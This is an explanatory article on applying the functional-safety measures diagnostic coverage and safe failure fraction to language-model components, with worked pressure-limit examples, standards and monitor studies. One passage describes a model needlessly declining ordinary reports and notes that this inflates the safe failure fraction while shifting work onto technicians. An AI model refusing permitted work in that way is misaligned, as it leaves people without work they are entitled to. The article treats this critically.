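# Diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction for language-model components

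## How functional safety counts detected and undetected failures

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection, such as a circuit that shuts a valve when a tank overfills or a device that brakes a train when it passes a red signal. Engineers in this field assume that the protection will sometimes fail. They want to know how many of those failures leave people exposed, and how many of the dangerous ones an automatic check detects in time. They express the answers as two ratios, diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction. Both ratios originated in hardware engineering. The same questions arise for a language model built into a larger system, where the typical failure is a fluent but wrong answer, and it is far from obvious that the ratios carry over. Judging whether they do requires first understanding what they measure in hardware.

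### Safety functions and integrity levels

The central standard is IEC 61508, issued by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and committees have based narrower standards on it for process plants, machinery, cars and railways. Its unit of analysis is the safety function, a specific protective action such as "close the inlet valve when the pressure in this vessel exceeds 16 bar". Such a function usually relies on a sensor, a logic solver (a small industrial computer) and a final element such as the valve.

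Each safety function gets a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk it has to remove. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the limits:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand (function needed less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (function needed more often, or continuously) |
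|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A function with a probability of failure on demand of 0.005 falls under SIL 2 and fails to stop the hazard about once in every 200 demands. The level also determines how strictly the manufacturer has to document, review and test the design, because the calculated probability omits some kinds of failure and depends on uncertain data. Some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic, but railway signalling relies on it.

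### Splitting the failure rate

If the valve closes for no reason, the plant stops, everybody notices, and somebody repairs the fault that afternoon. The stoppage costs money, and Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, adds that stopping and restarting a large facility brings some hazards of its own. But the vessel is never without protection. If the valve instead seizes in the open position, production goes on as before. Operators keep trusting a protection they no longer have, possibly for months, and discover the fault only when the pressure rises. An unnoticed failure is worse than a stoppage because nobody repairs it or compensates for it.

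Engineers therefore sort failures by their effect and by whether an automatic diagnostic reveals them. They write λ for a failure rate, usually in failures per billion hours (the unit is called FIT), and divide it into three:

- λS, the rate of safe failures, which push the system into its safe state;
- λDD, the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect;
- λDU, the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics miss.

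Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the detected share of the dangerous failures:

DC = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

Safe failure fraction (SFF) takes in the safe failures as well:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, interprets diagnostic coverage (DC) and safe failure fraction (SFF) as conditional probabilities. DC is the probability that a diagnostic detects a dangerous failure once it has occurred, while SFF is the probability that a failure of any kind, once it has occurred, is either safe or detected. The standard defines SFF for random hardware failures only, so it excludes design mistakes.

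A hypothetical pressure transmitter has failure rates of λS = 400 FIT, λDD = 450 FIT and λDU = 150 FIT. Its diagnostic coverage is 450/600, or 75 percent, so the miss rate is 25 percent. Its safe failure fraction is 850/1000, or 85 percent. The ten-point difference comes entirely from the 400 FIT of safe failures.

Lundteigen credits a detected dangerous failure only if somebody resolves it quickly compared with the time available to deal with the hazard, or if the detection itself forces the system into the safe state. An alarm that only sounds in an empty control room does not qualify. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, the current edition stresses a narrow reading of "safe failure", in which only failures that force the safe state count. A broken indicator lamp with no influence on the safety function is therefore not a safe failure. Without that rule, a manufacturer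 could improve the safe failure fraction by adding parts that play no role in the safety function.

### Where the numbers come from

Engineers calculate λDD and λDU for a new device because they can't observe these rates directly. They use a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), which Lundteigen traces to a 1999 paper by Goble and Brombacher. The analyst breaks the device into its parts, lists every way each part can fail, and gives each failure mode a rate, often from a handbook of component data. The analyst then decides whether each mode is safe or dangerous for the function in question, names any diagnostic that would reveal it, and credits that diagnostic with detecting a percentage of those failures. Adding up the rates in each category gives the rates for the whole device.

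The invented transmitter could have got its figures like this:

| Failure mode | Rate (FIT) | Effect on a high-pressure shutdown | Diagnostic and credit | λS | λDD | λDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal sticks at the top of its range | 400 | Needless shutdown | None needed | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal disappears | 300 | No measurement | Range check, 99% | 0 | 297 | 3 |
| Memory fault in the processor | 170 | Unreliable measurement | Memory self-test, 90% | 0 | 153 | 17 |
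| Reading drifts low but stays in range | 130 | Shutdown comes late or never | None, 0% | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| Total | 1000 | | | 400 | 450 | 150 |

The coverage credited to each diagnostic technique is the least rigorous part of the calculation. Part 2 of the standard, which covers hardware, grades techniques as low, medium or high, and an engineer may ordinarily claim at most 60, 90 or 99 percent coverage respectively. These limits are based on judgements about a type of technique, not on counts of the faults that a particular self-test has caught in a particular device.

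How common each failure mode is matters as much as the coverage credited to its diagnostic. Three of the four modes in the table need no diagnostic or have a good one, but coverage is only 75 percent because the remaining mode is common enough to supply 130 of the 150 undetected FIT. The range check detects a cut cable because a healthy transmitter of this kind always sends a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, and a cut cable carries none. A transmitter whose reading has drifted low still sends a normal current, so nothing in the signal reveals the fault. Lundteigen's analysis of a pressure transmitter likewise treats a broken cable as evident and a too-low reading, perhaps caused by a technician's calibration error, as hidden.

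Whether a failure is safe or dangerous depends on the function. If the same transmitter serves a function that must act when pressure falls too low, the classifications reverse. A reading that drifts low is now safe because it triggers a needless shutdown, and a signal stuck at the top of its range is dangerous because it disables the protection. Lundteigen therefore warns that no one can classify failures generically, and that data handbooks and certificates must state the use their classifications are based on.

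### Proof tests and the time a failure stays hidden

A proof test is meant to find the faults that diagnostics miss. It is a periodic trial of the safety function in which, for example, a technician applies a known pressure and checks whether the valve closes. Rausand notes that faults revealed only by a proof test do not count towards diagnostic coverage, because they may have been hidden since the previous test.

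How much protection is lost in the meantime follows from a short calculation. If dangerous undetected failures arrive at a constant rate, the probability that one is present at time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λDU·t). When the product λDU·t is small, as it normally is, this is very nearly λDU·t, a straight line rising from zero. Its average over a test interval of length T is half its final value:

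PFDavg ≈ λDU × T/2

Here PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand, the quantity in the SIL table. Intuitively, a failure is as likely to occur early in the test interval as late, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The derivation assumes that the test finds every failure and that the repair makes the device as good as new, and both assumptions are optimistic.

For the invented transmitter with a yearly test, λDU is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and T is 8,760 hours, which gives a PFDavg of about 0.00066. Detected failures are three times as frequent, but if each one disables the transmitter for eight hours until repaired, they add only 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8, or about 0.000004. The undetected failures contribute about 180 times as much to PFDavg, almost entirely because they last for months rather than hours. Diagnostic coverage helps by shortening that time, so a diagnostic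 that took months to respond would be no better than the proof test.

### How the safe failure fraction limits what a device may claim

The transmitter's PFDavg of 0.00066 is within the range for SIL 3, although the figures for the logic solver and the valve still have to be added. The transmitter is still not good enough for a SIL 3 function, because the standard also imposes architectural limits that depend on SFF.

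They depend on two other things besides. One is hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults that a subsystem can suffer and still do its job. A single transmitter has a tolerance of 0; a pair in which either can trigger the shutdown has a tolerance of 1. The other is the type of device. Type A covers simple equipment whose failure modes are all known, whose behaviour on failure is predictable and for which good failure data exist, such as most valves and switches. Anything that falls short on one of these counts is Type B. Controllers usually end up there, since their software makes it impossible to be certain of every failure mode. For Type B the highest level that a subsystem may claim is as follows:

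| Safe failure fraction | Fault tolerance 0 | Fault tolerance 1 | Fault tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

The thresholds of 60, 90 and 99 percent are also used to grade diagnostic techniques, but here they apply to safe failure fraction (SFF), and the two uses are easy to confuse. A Type A device used singly may claim one safety integrity level higher than a Type B device in every SFF band except the highest.

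Treated as Type B, the hypothetical transmitter with its SFF of 85 percent may serve a SIL 1 function alone or a SIL 2 function as one of a pair, regardless of its PFDavg. Lundteigen explains these limits as "brake pads" on engineers' trust in their own calculations, because optimistic failure rates produce a PFDavg that is too low, which leads to a design with too little redundancy.

To reach SIL 2 with one transmitter, the designer would have to bring λDU below 100 FIT by detecting more than 50 of the 150 FIT that now go undetected. Perfecting the range check and the memory test would gain only 20 FIT, so closing the gap requires a check for readings that are in range but wrong. (More safe failures would also raise SFF without making anyone safer, which is a common criticism of the measure.) Suppose the designer adds a second transmitter purely for comparison and credits the comparison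 with detecting 90 percent of the drift failures. λDD then rises to 567 FIT and λDU falls to 33 FIT. This raises coverage to 94.5 percent and SFF to 96.7 percent, which puts SIL 2 within reach.

The 2010 edition also added an alternative that does not use SFF, which engineers call Route 2H. The required fault tolerance depends only on the SIL, regardless of the type of device. It is 0 for SIL 1 and for SIL 2 functions that are rarely needed, 1 for SIL 2 functions in frequent or continuous use and for SIL 3, and 2 for SIL 4. The manufacturer must have failure rates from real operation in similar conditions, and must calculate with cautious values that allow for the uncertainty in them. There is no agreed minimum amount of operating experience. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification company Exida of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which a thousand devices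 would take about 3.4 years to accumulate. A hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the record, in which case the manufacturer must collect the data again.

These rules come from the second edition of the standard, published on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010) and still in force. Voting on the third edition of Part 2 closed on 13 November 2026, but the document is still in development (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The revised Part 2 introduces requirements on diagnostic functions. Changes to Part 1 include a clarification of the scope with regard to artificial intelligence, and the revised software part puts the guidance on data-driven systems in its own annex (IEC, 2026).

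### Semantic errors and their detectors

A language-model component is a part of a larger system whose output comes from a language model. The model may work alone or as an agent, which works through a task in steps and calls tools such as a database or a command line. The plant might use such a component to read inspection reports and enter each vessel's permitted pressure in the maintenance system, where technicians look it up when they set the shutdown. If a report gives a limit of 16 bar, the component might return nothing, or text that the maintenance system cannot read. It might reply that it found no limit and leave the field for a person to fill in. It might also enter the wrong limit, such as 19 bar.

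The 19 is a semantic error, meaning an output that is well formed but wrong in content for the task. It has the right unit, is in the right field, and is a believable pressure for a vessel, so it resembles the transmitter that drifts low without leaving its range. It is a dangerous failure because a technician who relies on it will set the shutdown too high, and the vessel will lose a protection that everyone thinks it has. An entry of 13 bar would be just as wrong, but it would be a safe failure because it would only stop the plant too early. As with the transmitter, the classification depends on the function. The reply that no limit was found is a safe failure here, since nothing happens until a person looks up the figure, but silence would be a dangerous failure in a component that has to warn operators of a gas leak.

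The same calculation works when failures are counted per output instead of per hour. Suppose the component handles 1,000 reports, declines 20 of them needlessly and enters a limit that is too high in 40, of which automatic checks flag 30. If there are no other failures, coverage is 30/40, or 75 percent, and the safe failure fraction is (20 + 30)/(20 + 40), or 83 percent. However, the maintenance system doesn't show the total of 40 errors. It shows only the 30 flags and 20 empty fields. The other ten errors look like correct entries, and someone can find them only by going back to the reports.

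The automatic checks in this example are detectors. A detector is any automatic check that flags an output or action as wrong, and it corresponds to a diagnostic in the standards. Rausand distinguishes two techniques of diagnostic testing in hardware, and both have analogues for language models. A reference diagnostic checks a circuit against its known characteristics, such as voltage or signal timing. A comparison diagnostic compares data from two or more units.

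The simplest reference check on a language model tests the form of the output, such as whether the field is filled, whether the entry is a number, and whether it lies between 1 and 40 bar. This catches broken outputs much as the range check catches a broken cable, but the 19 still passes. To check the content, a detector needs something to compare it with. A program can search the report for the figure that the model entered and raise a flag if it is not there. It can also run the model's code against a set of tests, or repeat a calculation. If the task provides no such reference, the model's own signals may help, such as the probability it assigned to the words it produced. This assumes that errors tend to come with low confidence, so the check misses errors made with high confidence.

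One form of comparison is to ask the model the same question five times and flag the answer if the replies disagree. Another is to give a second model the report and the entry and ask whether they match. With an agent, a monitoring model can read each proposed action before the system carries it out. A monthly human review of a sample of entries is closer to a proof test. An error in the sample will have been there for about half a month on average before anyone sees it, and the review won't detect errors outside the sample.

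A detector that flags every output has 100 percent coverage but is useless, so a report of coverage also has to give the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the detector flags. Detection latency, the time from when an error occurs to when a detector flags it, matters too. For an agent, latency can also be counted in steps, since each further step may build on the error.

Comparison can miss an error that both components share. If the same technician calibrates both transmitters against the same faulty gauge, they will agree and both be wrong. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and Lundteigen puts the typical share of such failures at 1 to 10 percent of dangerous undetected failures. Two language models trained on much the same text may misread a report in the same way. Engineers would have to measure that rate on the models themselves, because it can't be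 inferred from the figure for valves and transmitters.

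## Whether the measures apply to a language model at all

The pressure-limit example treated wrong entries like failed parts, with a frequency that engineers could measure and some share caught by automatic checks. Many safety engineers would object to giving wrong entries a failure rate, because in IEC 61508 only hardware that breaks at random has one. A language model that enters 19 bar where the report gives 16 has not broken. Its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, have not changed, and with those weights the model produces 19 from this particular report.

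### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure comes from wear, corrosion, radiation or some other physical process. Nobody can predict when a particular transmitter will fail, but a large number of identical transmitters fail at a fairly steady rate, λ. IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which engineers can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. The same definition appears in *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

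Software failures are systematic. Suppose an ordinary program reads the inspection reports and mishandles any pressure given in pounds per square inch (psi). Every copy has the same fault, including a freshly installed one, and a second copy running in parallel makes the same mistake. Software does not wear out, so the standard relies on the rigour of development instead of a failure rate.

The car industry's version of the standard, ISO 26262, works the same way. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, count 83 software methods in it, from coding guidelines to types of testing. How strongly the standard recommends each one depends on the risk class of the hazard. This approach assumes that enough rigour brings the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, without anyone having to measure an error rate.

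By this logic, a language model's wrong answer is also a systematic failure. Its cause lies in the training data, the training procedure or the prompt, and only changing one of these removes it. On a strict reading, the model has no λDD or λDU, and therefore no diagnostic coverage or safe failure fraction.

Under the strict reading, the methods that are supposed to replace the failure rate don't fit a language model either. Salay and Czarnecki point out that nobody can write a complete specification for a task such as recognising a pedestrian, or read a neural network as one reads a program. They calculated what share of the ISO 26262 methods remains usable under each of these obstacles, weighting the methods by how strongly the standard recommends them. About half of the verification and testing methods remain usable when the software is readable but has no specification. When it has a specification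 but is unreadable, 97 percent of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26 percent of the verification methods do. Both obstacles usually apply to a language model, so it has neither a failure rate nor an accepted substitute for one.

Salay and Czarnecki also contrast test-set errors with hardware failures. A very low error rate would be acceptable in hardware, because nobody can eliminate random failures. Programmers can eliminate every software error on a known input, so each failed test is serious and someone has to assess it. This standard is hard for machine learning to meet, because a trained model nearly always fails some tests. Developers also can't simply repair one failed case, since TR 5469 warns that training data added to address one risk can affect how the model handles others. Salay and Czarnecki still allow a maximum error rate, which depends on the safety requirement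 and its risk class, but they give no figures.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) outright rejects applying hardware techniques to machine-learning models. Hardware analysts know what each part should do and how often it fails, but no one has comparable knowledge of a machine-learning model. Khlaaf considers it infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and adds that trying to do so does not help uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. Component analysis also misses harms that emerge only from the system as a whole.

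The point about design problems is correct but incomplete. Nobody can learn from a coverage of 75 percent why the model misreads reports, but an engineer deciding whether the plant needs another check still has to know how many errors get past the present ones. Khlaaf rejects failure rates for components but allows for the probability of a hazard in a defined use. An example in the same paper gives a likelihood of between 0.001 and 0.1 for the hazard that a language model produces biased text.

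### A probability of error per demand

Engineers who want to keep the ratios can accept that the fault is fixed and point out that the inputs vary. If three in every thousand reports give the limit in psi and the program mishandles all of them, the next report has a 0.3 percent chance of producing a wrong entry. The program is deterministic, so this chance comes from the arrival of reports, which nobody at the plant controls. The distribution of tasks and inputs that a component receives in use is called its operational profile.

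Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this idea to classifiers, models that assign each input to a category. They measure the probability that the model misclassifies a random input. To estimate it, they divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate how often inputs in real use fall in each region and how often the model errs there, multiply the two figures, and add up the results. They point out that engineers already test conventional software against operational profiles, and that industry standards support this. The same statistics apply when only dangerous errors are counted.

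In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critique of TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) grants that statistical techniques could in theory evaluate software whose inner workings are hard to analyze, but calls their use on safety-related software controversial.

A language model adds a second source of randomness. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same report might yield 16 in nine runs and 19 in the tenth. That report has its own error probability of 10 percent, and the component's error probability is the average over all reports in the profile.

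In symbols, let P(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and p(y|x) the probability that the model answers x with y. The probability of a dangerous undetected error per demand is

pDU = Σ P(x) · p(y|x)

where the sum runs over all pairs in which y is a dangerous error for x and no detector flags it in time. (If the detector also behaves randomly, as a second language model may, each term includes the probability that it raises no flag.) The corresponding sum over flagged dangerous errors is pDD, and the sum over safe failures is pS. The two ratios keep their form:

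DC = pDD / (pDD + pDU)

SFF = (pS + pDD) / (pS + pDD + pDU)

In the pressure-limit example, the 1,000 reports gave estimates of 0.020 for pS, 0.030 for pDD and 0.010 for pDU, so both ratios are the same as before.

The hardware formula for the average probability of failure on demand, λDU × T/2, does not apply to a language model. It describes faults that arise during operation and stay hidden until the next proof test, whereas the model's faults have been present since training. Testing does not restore the model to as-new condition, and testing more often does not lower the probability of failure on the next report, so pDU replaces the formula directly. A monthly review is still useful because it shortens the time a wrong entry stays in the maintenance system.

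Errors are also less independent than hardware failures. If one inspector writes sixes that look like nines, the model may misread fifty of that inspector's reports in the same week, while it would be very unusual for fifty transmitters to fail in the same week. An average of one undetected error per hundred reports can mean long periods without one, followed by a batch of wrong limits for one part of the plant. Running the model twice gives little protection against such a batch, since both runs start from the same handwriting.

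### What the figure depends on

A per-demand figure holds for one operational profile. Suppose that the 1,000 reports consisted of two kinds, with these results:

| Reports | Dangerous errors | Flagged | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 typed | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 200 handwritten | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 75% |

A second plant installs the same model with the same checks, but 800 of its 1,000 reports are handwritten. If the error and detection rates for each kind of report stay the same, the second plant can expect 85 dangerous errors, of which the checks flag between 52 and 53. Coverage falls to about 62 percent, and the rate of undetected dangerous errors rises from 1 percent to more than 3 percent. Coverage is an average over errors, so the inputs that cause the most errors influence it most.

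A general-purpose chatbot has no operational profile. Khlaaf argues that nobody can evaluate the risks of general models while their developers leave the conditions of use undefined, because the number of possible applications is too large. Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. This would also define the range of inputs that an operational profile has to cover, but not how often each one occurs.

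The figure also applies only to one version of the model and one prompt set-up, meaning the instructions, the material supplied with each request and the sampling settings. Changing any of these can alter p(y|x), and therefore both the errors the model makes and the share of them that the detectors catch.

Analysts also lose the failure-mode table that supplied the transmitter's rates. They can list kinds of semantic error, such as a misread digit, a limit copied from the wrong vessel, or a test pressure mistaken for an operating limit, and TR 5469 suggests a structured search with guide words to find them. But no handbook gives the frequency of a misread digit, and without a list of parts, analysts can't tell when the list of errors is complete. Engineers therefore have to measure pDD and pDU on actual outputs. They also can't use the standard's ready-made credits for diagnostic techniques.

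Safe failure fraction (SFF) is more misleading than coverage because it rises when the model needlessly declines more reports. If the model needlessly declined 200 reports instead of 20, while the 40 dangerous errors and the 30 flags stayed the same, SFF would rise from 83 to 96 percent. In the table for Type B devices, that moves a single component from SIL 1 to SIL 2. The technicians would have to fill in 180 more empty fields by hand, and ten wrong limits would still be in the system.

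### From accuracy to a tolerable rate

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, compares model accuracy with the tolerable hazard rates for railway functions, which match the hourly limits in the SIL table. AI developers typically aim for an accuracy of 80 to 99 percent. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues conclude that such models fall short of the limits. They also report that railways currently use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical.

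They may well be right about a task such as spotting obstacles on the track, but the two numbers measure different things. Accuracy counts errors per input, harmless ones included. A hazard rate counts dangerous events per hour, after all protection has had its effect. Converting one into the other takes three more quantities:

undetected dangerous errors per hour = decisions per hour × error rate × dangerous share × (1 − DC)

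A model with 99 percent accuracy that makes 1,000 decisions an hour makes about ten errors an hour. If a tenth of those are dangerous, it makes one dangerous error an hour. Even the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour would allow its detectors to miss only one dangerous error in 100,000. That requires 99.999 percent coverage, far above the highest coverage that IEC 61508 credits.

If the plant needs the model's function less than once a year, the table for failures on demand applies instead. One input in 1,000 then leads to a dangerous error before any detector has acted, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. So accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether a model falls short. This second result is optimistic, however, because an event that happens less than once a year is probably rare in the test data too, and the 99 percent may not hold for it. Even a good result would not be enough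 to give the component a SIL, because the standard's development requirements would still apply.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose to derive a target for the model itself. They borrow it from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people near machinery. The output has to be safe with a probability P that satisfies

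P > 1 − L/D

where L is the highest permitted frequency of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. For SIL 3 they arrive at a minimum of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one dangerous output in 40 million. Since the SIL 3 limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, this implies four demands an hour. The lowest of the specification's six performance classes tolerates about one dangerous output in 400.

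Their example is a model that estimates the distance to an object. They assume that its outputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and count an output as safe if it lies within an allowable range. For only one output in 40 million to fall outside, the range has to extend about 5.6 standard deviations either side of the mean. Ordinary tests produce too few outputs that far from the mean to check the shape of the curve there, so the result depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution.

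Engineers have no curve to assume for errors in the pressure limits. Wrong entries depend on handwriting, page layout and which other vessels the report mentions, and a limit copied from the wrong vessel can be off by any amount. The target L/D still makes sense, but engineers would have to show that they meet it by counting errors in samples large enough to measure such small probabilities. Morikawa and Matsubara rate their method as one of the two least burdensome of the five they compare, though they concede that there is little experience with it. They also believe that current standards forbid, or strongly discourage, safety requirements that include probabilistic behaviour, so the standards would have to change before their proposal could be used.

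### Crediting a monitor with coverage

Another of their five options leaves the model's own error rate out of the safety argument. It assigns the integrity level to a separate monitor and treats the model as a component with no safety role. Yang and Wang (2025) develop such a framework in *Taming Silent Failures* and describe it in diagnostic terms. ISO 26262 requires independent safety mechanisms with sufficient diagnostic coverage, and they argue that a runtime monitor, a program that checks the model's outputs during operation, can provide that coverage.

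Yang and Wang tested a safety monitor in a driving simulator, on a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. Engineers write a safety rule in a formal logic, and a tool turns the rule into a monitor. In this test, the rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor flagged 29 of the 31, or 93.5 percent, and raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

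The 93.5 percent figure has the form of a diagnostic coverage, but it would be hard to defend as one. Yang and Wang designed the difficult scenarios to provoke failures and did not draw them from an operational profile, so the figure is not weighted by how often each failure occurs on the road. They also counted a run as a failure when the output broke the same safety rule that the monitor checks, which favours a high score. The sample of 31 failures is also too small to distinguish a coverage of 80 percent from one of 99 percent.

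The two misses matter most for language models. In both, the network labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The monitor had no rule against these semantic errors. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must not label an actual pedestrian as a statue. That rule works in a simulator, where the true identity of every object is available. A monitor in a real car would first have to recognise the pedestrian by itself.

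The same difficulty applies to the pressure limits. Enforcing a rule that the entry must match the report requires a second reading of the report, and the second reader also has an error rate.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, was published on 8 January 2024, and the British Standards Institution lists it as current. As a technical report, it gives guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, although Ladkin notes that courts take such documents as a sign of what the profession considers good practice.

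TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I under existing safety standards. For Class II, they can use additional methods to fill the gaps those standards leave. When the report appeared, no one knew of a set of methods sufficient for Class III. Deep-learning models, which include language models, are likely to fall into Class II or III.

The report partly supports the operational-profile argument about error rates. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, evaluators cannot obtain a hard upper bound on the error rate, but they can determine a confidence interval for the maximum error for a given input distribution. The key assumption is that the test data resemble the data in use. The report calls extending statistical assumptions from hardware to AI relatively novel, and it allows such statistical evidence to help justify Class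 II and even Class III technology.

It also advises evaluators to include rare, high-impact events in the data more often than they would occur in real use. This helps expose dangerous errors, but it distorts a coverage figure, which has to weight errors by how often they occur. The evaluator would therefore need to convert the results back to real frequencies.

Developers may build a monitor with or without AI, but if they use AI, they have to consider how independent the monitor is of the system it checks. According to the report, they should also consider which faults the monitor detects, how those faults become visible in operation, how well different monitors perform on benchmarks and what intervention follows a detection. The clause sets no limits like the 60, 90 and 99 percent in IEC 61508, so an assessor can't use it to credit a particular monitor with a particular coverage. The report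 assigns a separate usage level to AI that performs diagnostics inside a safety system, so a language model that checks another language model would need its own justification.

ISO and IEC are preparing a more demanding successor, the technical specification TS 22440. The German standards body DIN's page for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, still lists it as a project, begun in February 2025. Part 1 will contain requirements for AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system that uses AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The scope summary mentions neither error rates nor diagnostic coverage. Part 3 will consist of examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's entry for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

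In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) says TS 22440 is meant to set out how critical systems may use "encapsulated" deep networks, meaning networks enclosed in other protection. He also says that nobody he knows who is working on the third edition of IEC 61508 sees any way for a deep network to meet the requirements of Part 3, which covers software. This is one engineer's account of his colleagues, but it fits the strict reading, under which the safety argument has to come from the protection around the network.

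ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, also covers road vehicles. Yang and Wang say it calls for processes to manage the risks of learned components, including unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and for monitoring throughout the vehicle's life. They cite no numerical threshold from it, and they base their argument about diagnostic coverage on ISO 26262.

### Hardware faults under the model

The classical measures apply unchanged to the processors and memory that run the model. Radiation or a weak circuit can flip a bit in this hardware. Such flips are random failures in the original sense, because they occur at an hourly rate that doesn't depend on what the model learned. TR 5469 treats these flips like faults in any other computer and refers engineers to the fault models in Part 2 of IEC 61508.

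The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit flips. Many language models store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. If a weight is 0.5, a flip in the last bit of the fraction changes it to about 0.504, which will rarely alter an answer. A flip in the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the likely result is gibberish or a numerical error that a simple check detects. The dangerous flips have an intermediate effect, leaving the output fluent but wrong, for example with a 19 where there should be a 16.

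Engineers can measure how often this happens by fault injection. They flip a random bit, run the model on a set of inputs, compare the outputs with the undamaged model's, and repeat the trial many times. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition recommends such trials on individual weights as a stand-in for hardware faults, and cites research showing that deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to these errors. The finding may not transfer fully to language models, because a language model takes each word it produces as input for the next, so one altered word can affect everything that follows.

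Suppose bit flips occur in a processor at 1,000 FIT, and fault injection shows that 2 percent of them cause a dangerous wrong output. The dangerous failure rate is then 20 FIT. If 16 of the 20 come from flips in stored weights, the software can detect practically all of those by recalculating a checksum every minute, provided that the system holds back its entries until the next check succeeds. The other 4 FIT come from flips in temporary results, which the checksum cannot detect because they leave no trace. Diagnostic coverage is therefore 16/20, or 80 percent, and λDU is 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

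A supplier could truthfully print that figure on a data sheet, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about the safety of the entries. At ten reports an hour, the undetected semantic errors in the pressure-limit example occur at a rate of 0.1 per hour, 25 million times as often.

Fault injection is convenient because each trial's output can be compared with the undamaged model's output for the same prompt and random choices. Nobody has to read the inspection report to see that something has changed. But if the undamaged model also enters the wrong limit of 19, the comparison shows no difference and the error does not count as a failure.

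## What ground truth an estimate of coverage needs

Someone has to know that the limit in the report is 16 to count an output of 19 as a failure. That knowledge is the ground truth, the independent fact or judgement used to decide whether an output is right or wrong. It is easy to get for flagged outputs, because a person goes back to the report to check them, but nobody has a reason to check the unflagged outputs, where the missed errors are.

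### Errors among the unflagged outputs

Suppose the component has entered 10,000 pressure limits and its detectors have flagged 300. Engineers compare the flagged entries with the reports and find that 180 are wrong. Technicians complain about 20 wrong entries that the detectors missed. For simplicity, every wrong entry in this example is too high and therefore dangerous. The detectors seem to have caught 180 of 200 errors, a coverage of 90 percent.

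The engineers then pick 500 of the 9,700 unflagged entries at random and check those too. Ten of the 500, or 2 percent, are wrong. If that rate holds for all unflagged entries, the detectors missed about 194 errors, including the 20 that technicians noticed. Coverage is then 180/374, or 48 percent.

Ten errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate runs from just under 1 percent to about 3.7 percent, which means between 93 and 354 missed errors and coverage between 34 and 66 percent. The engineers can still rule out coverage of 90 percent.

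In symbols, let C be the number of errors caught, U the number of unflagged outputs, and m the number of errors found in a random sample of n unflagged outputs. Then

DC ≈ C / (C + U × m/n)

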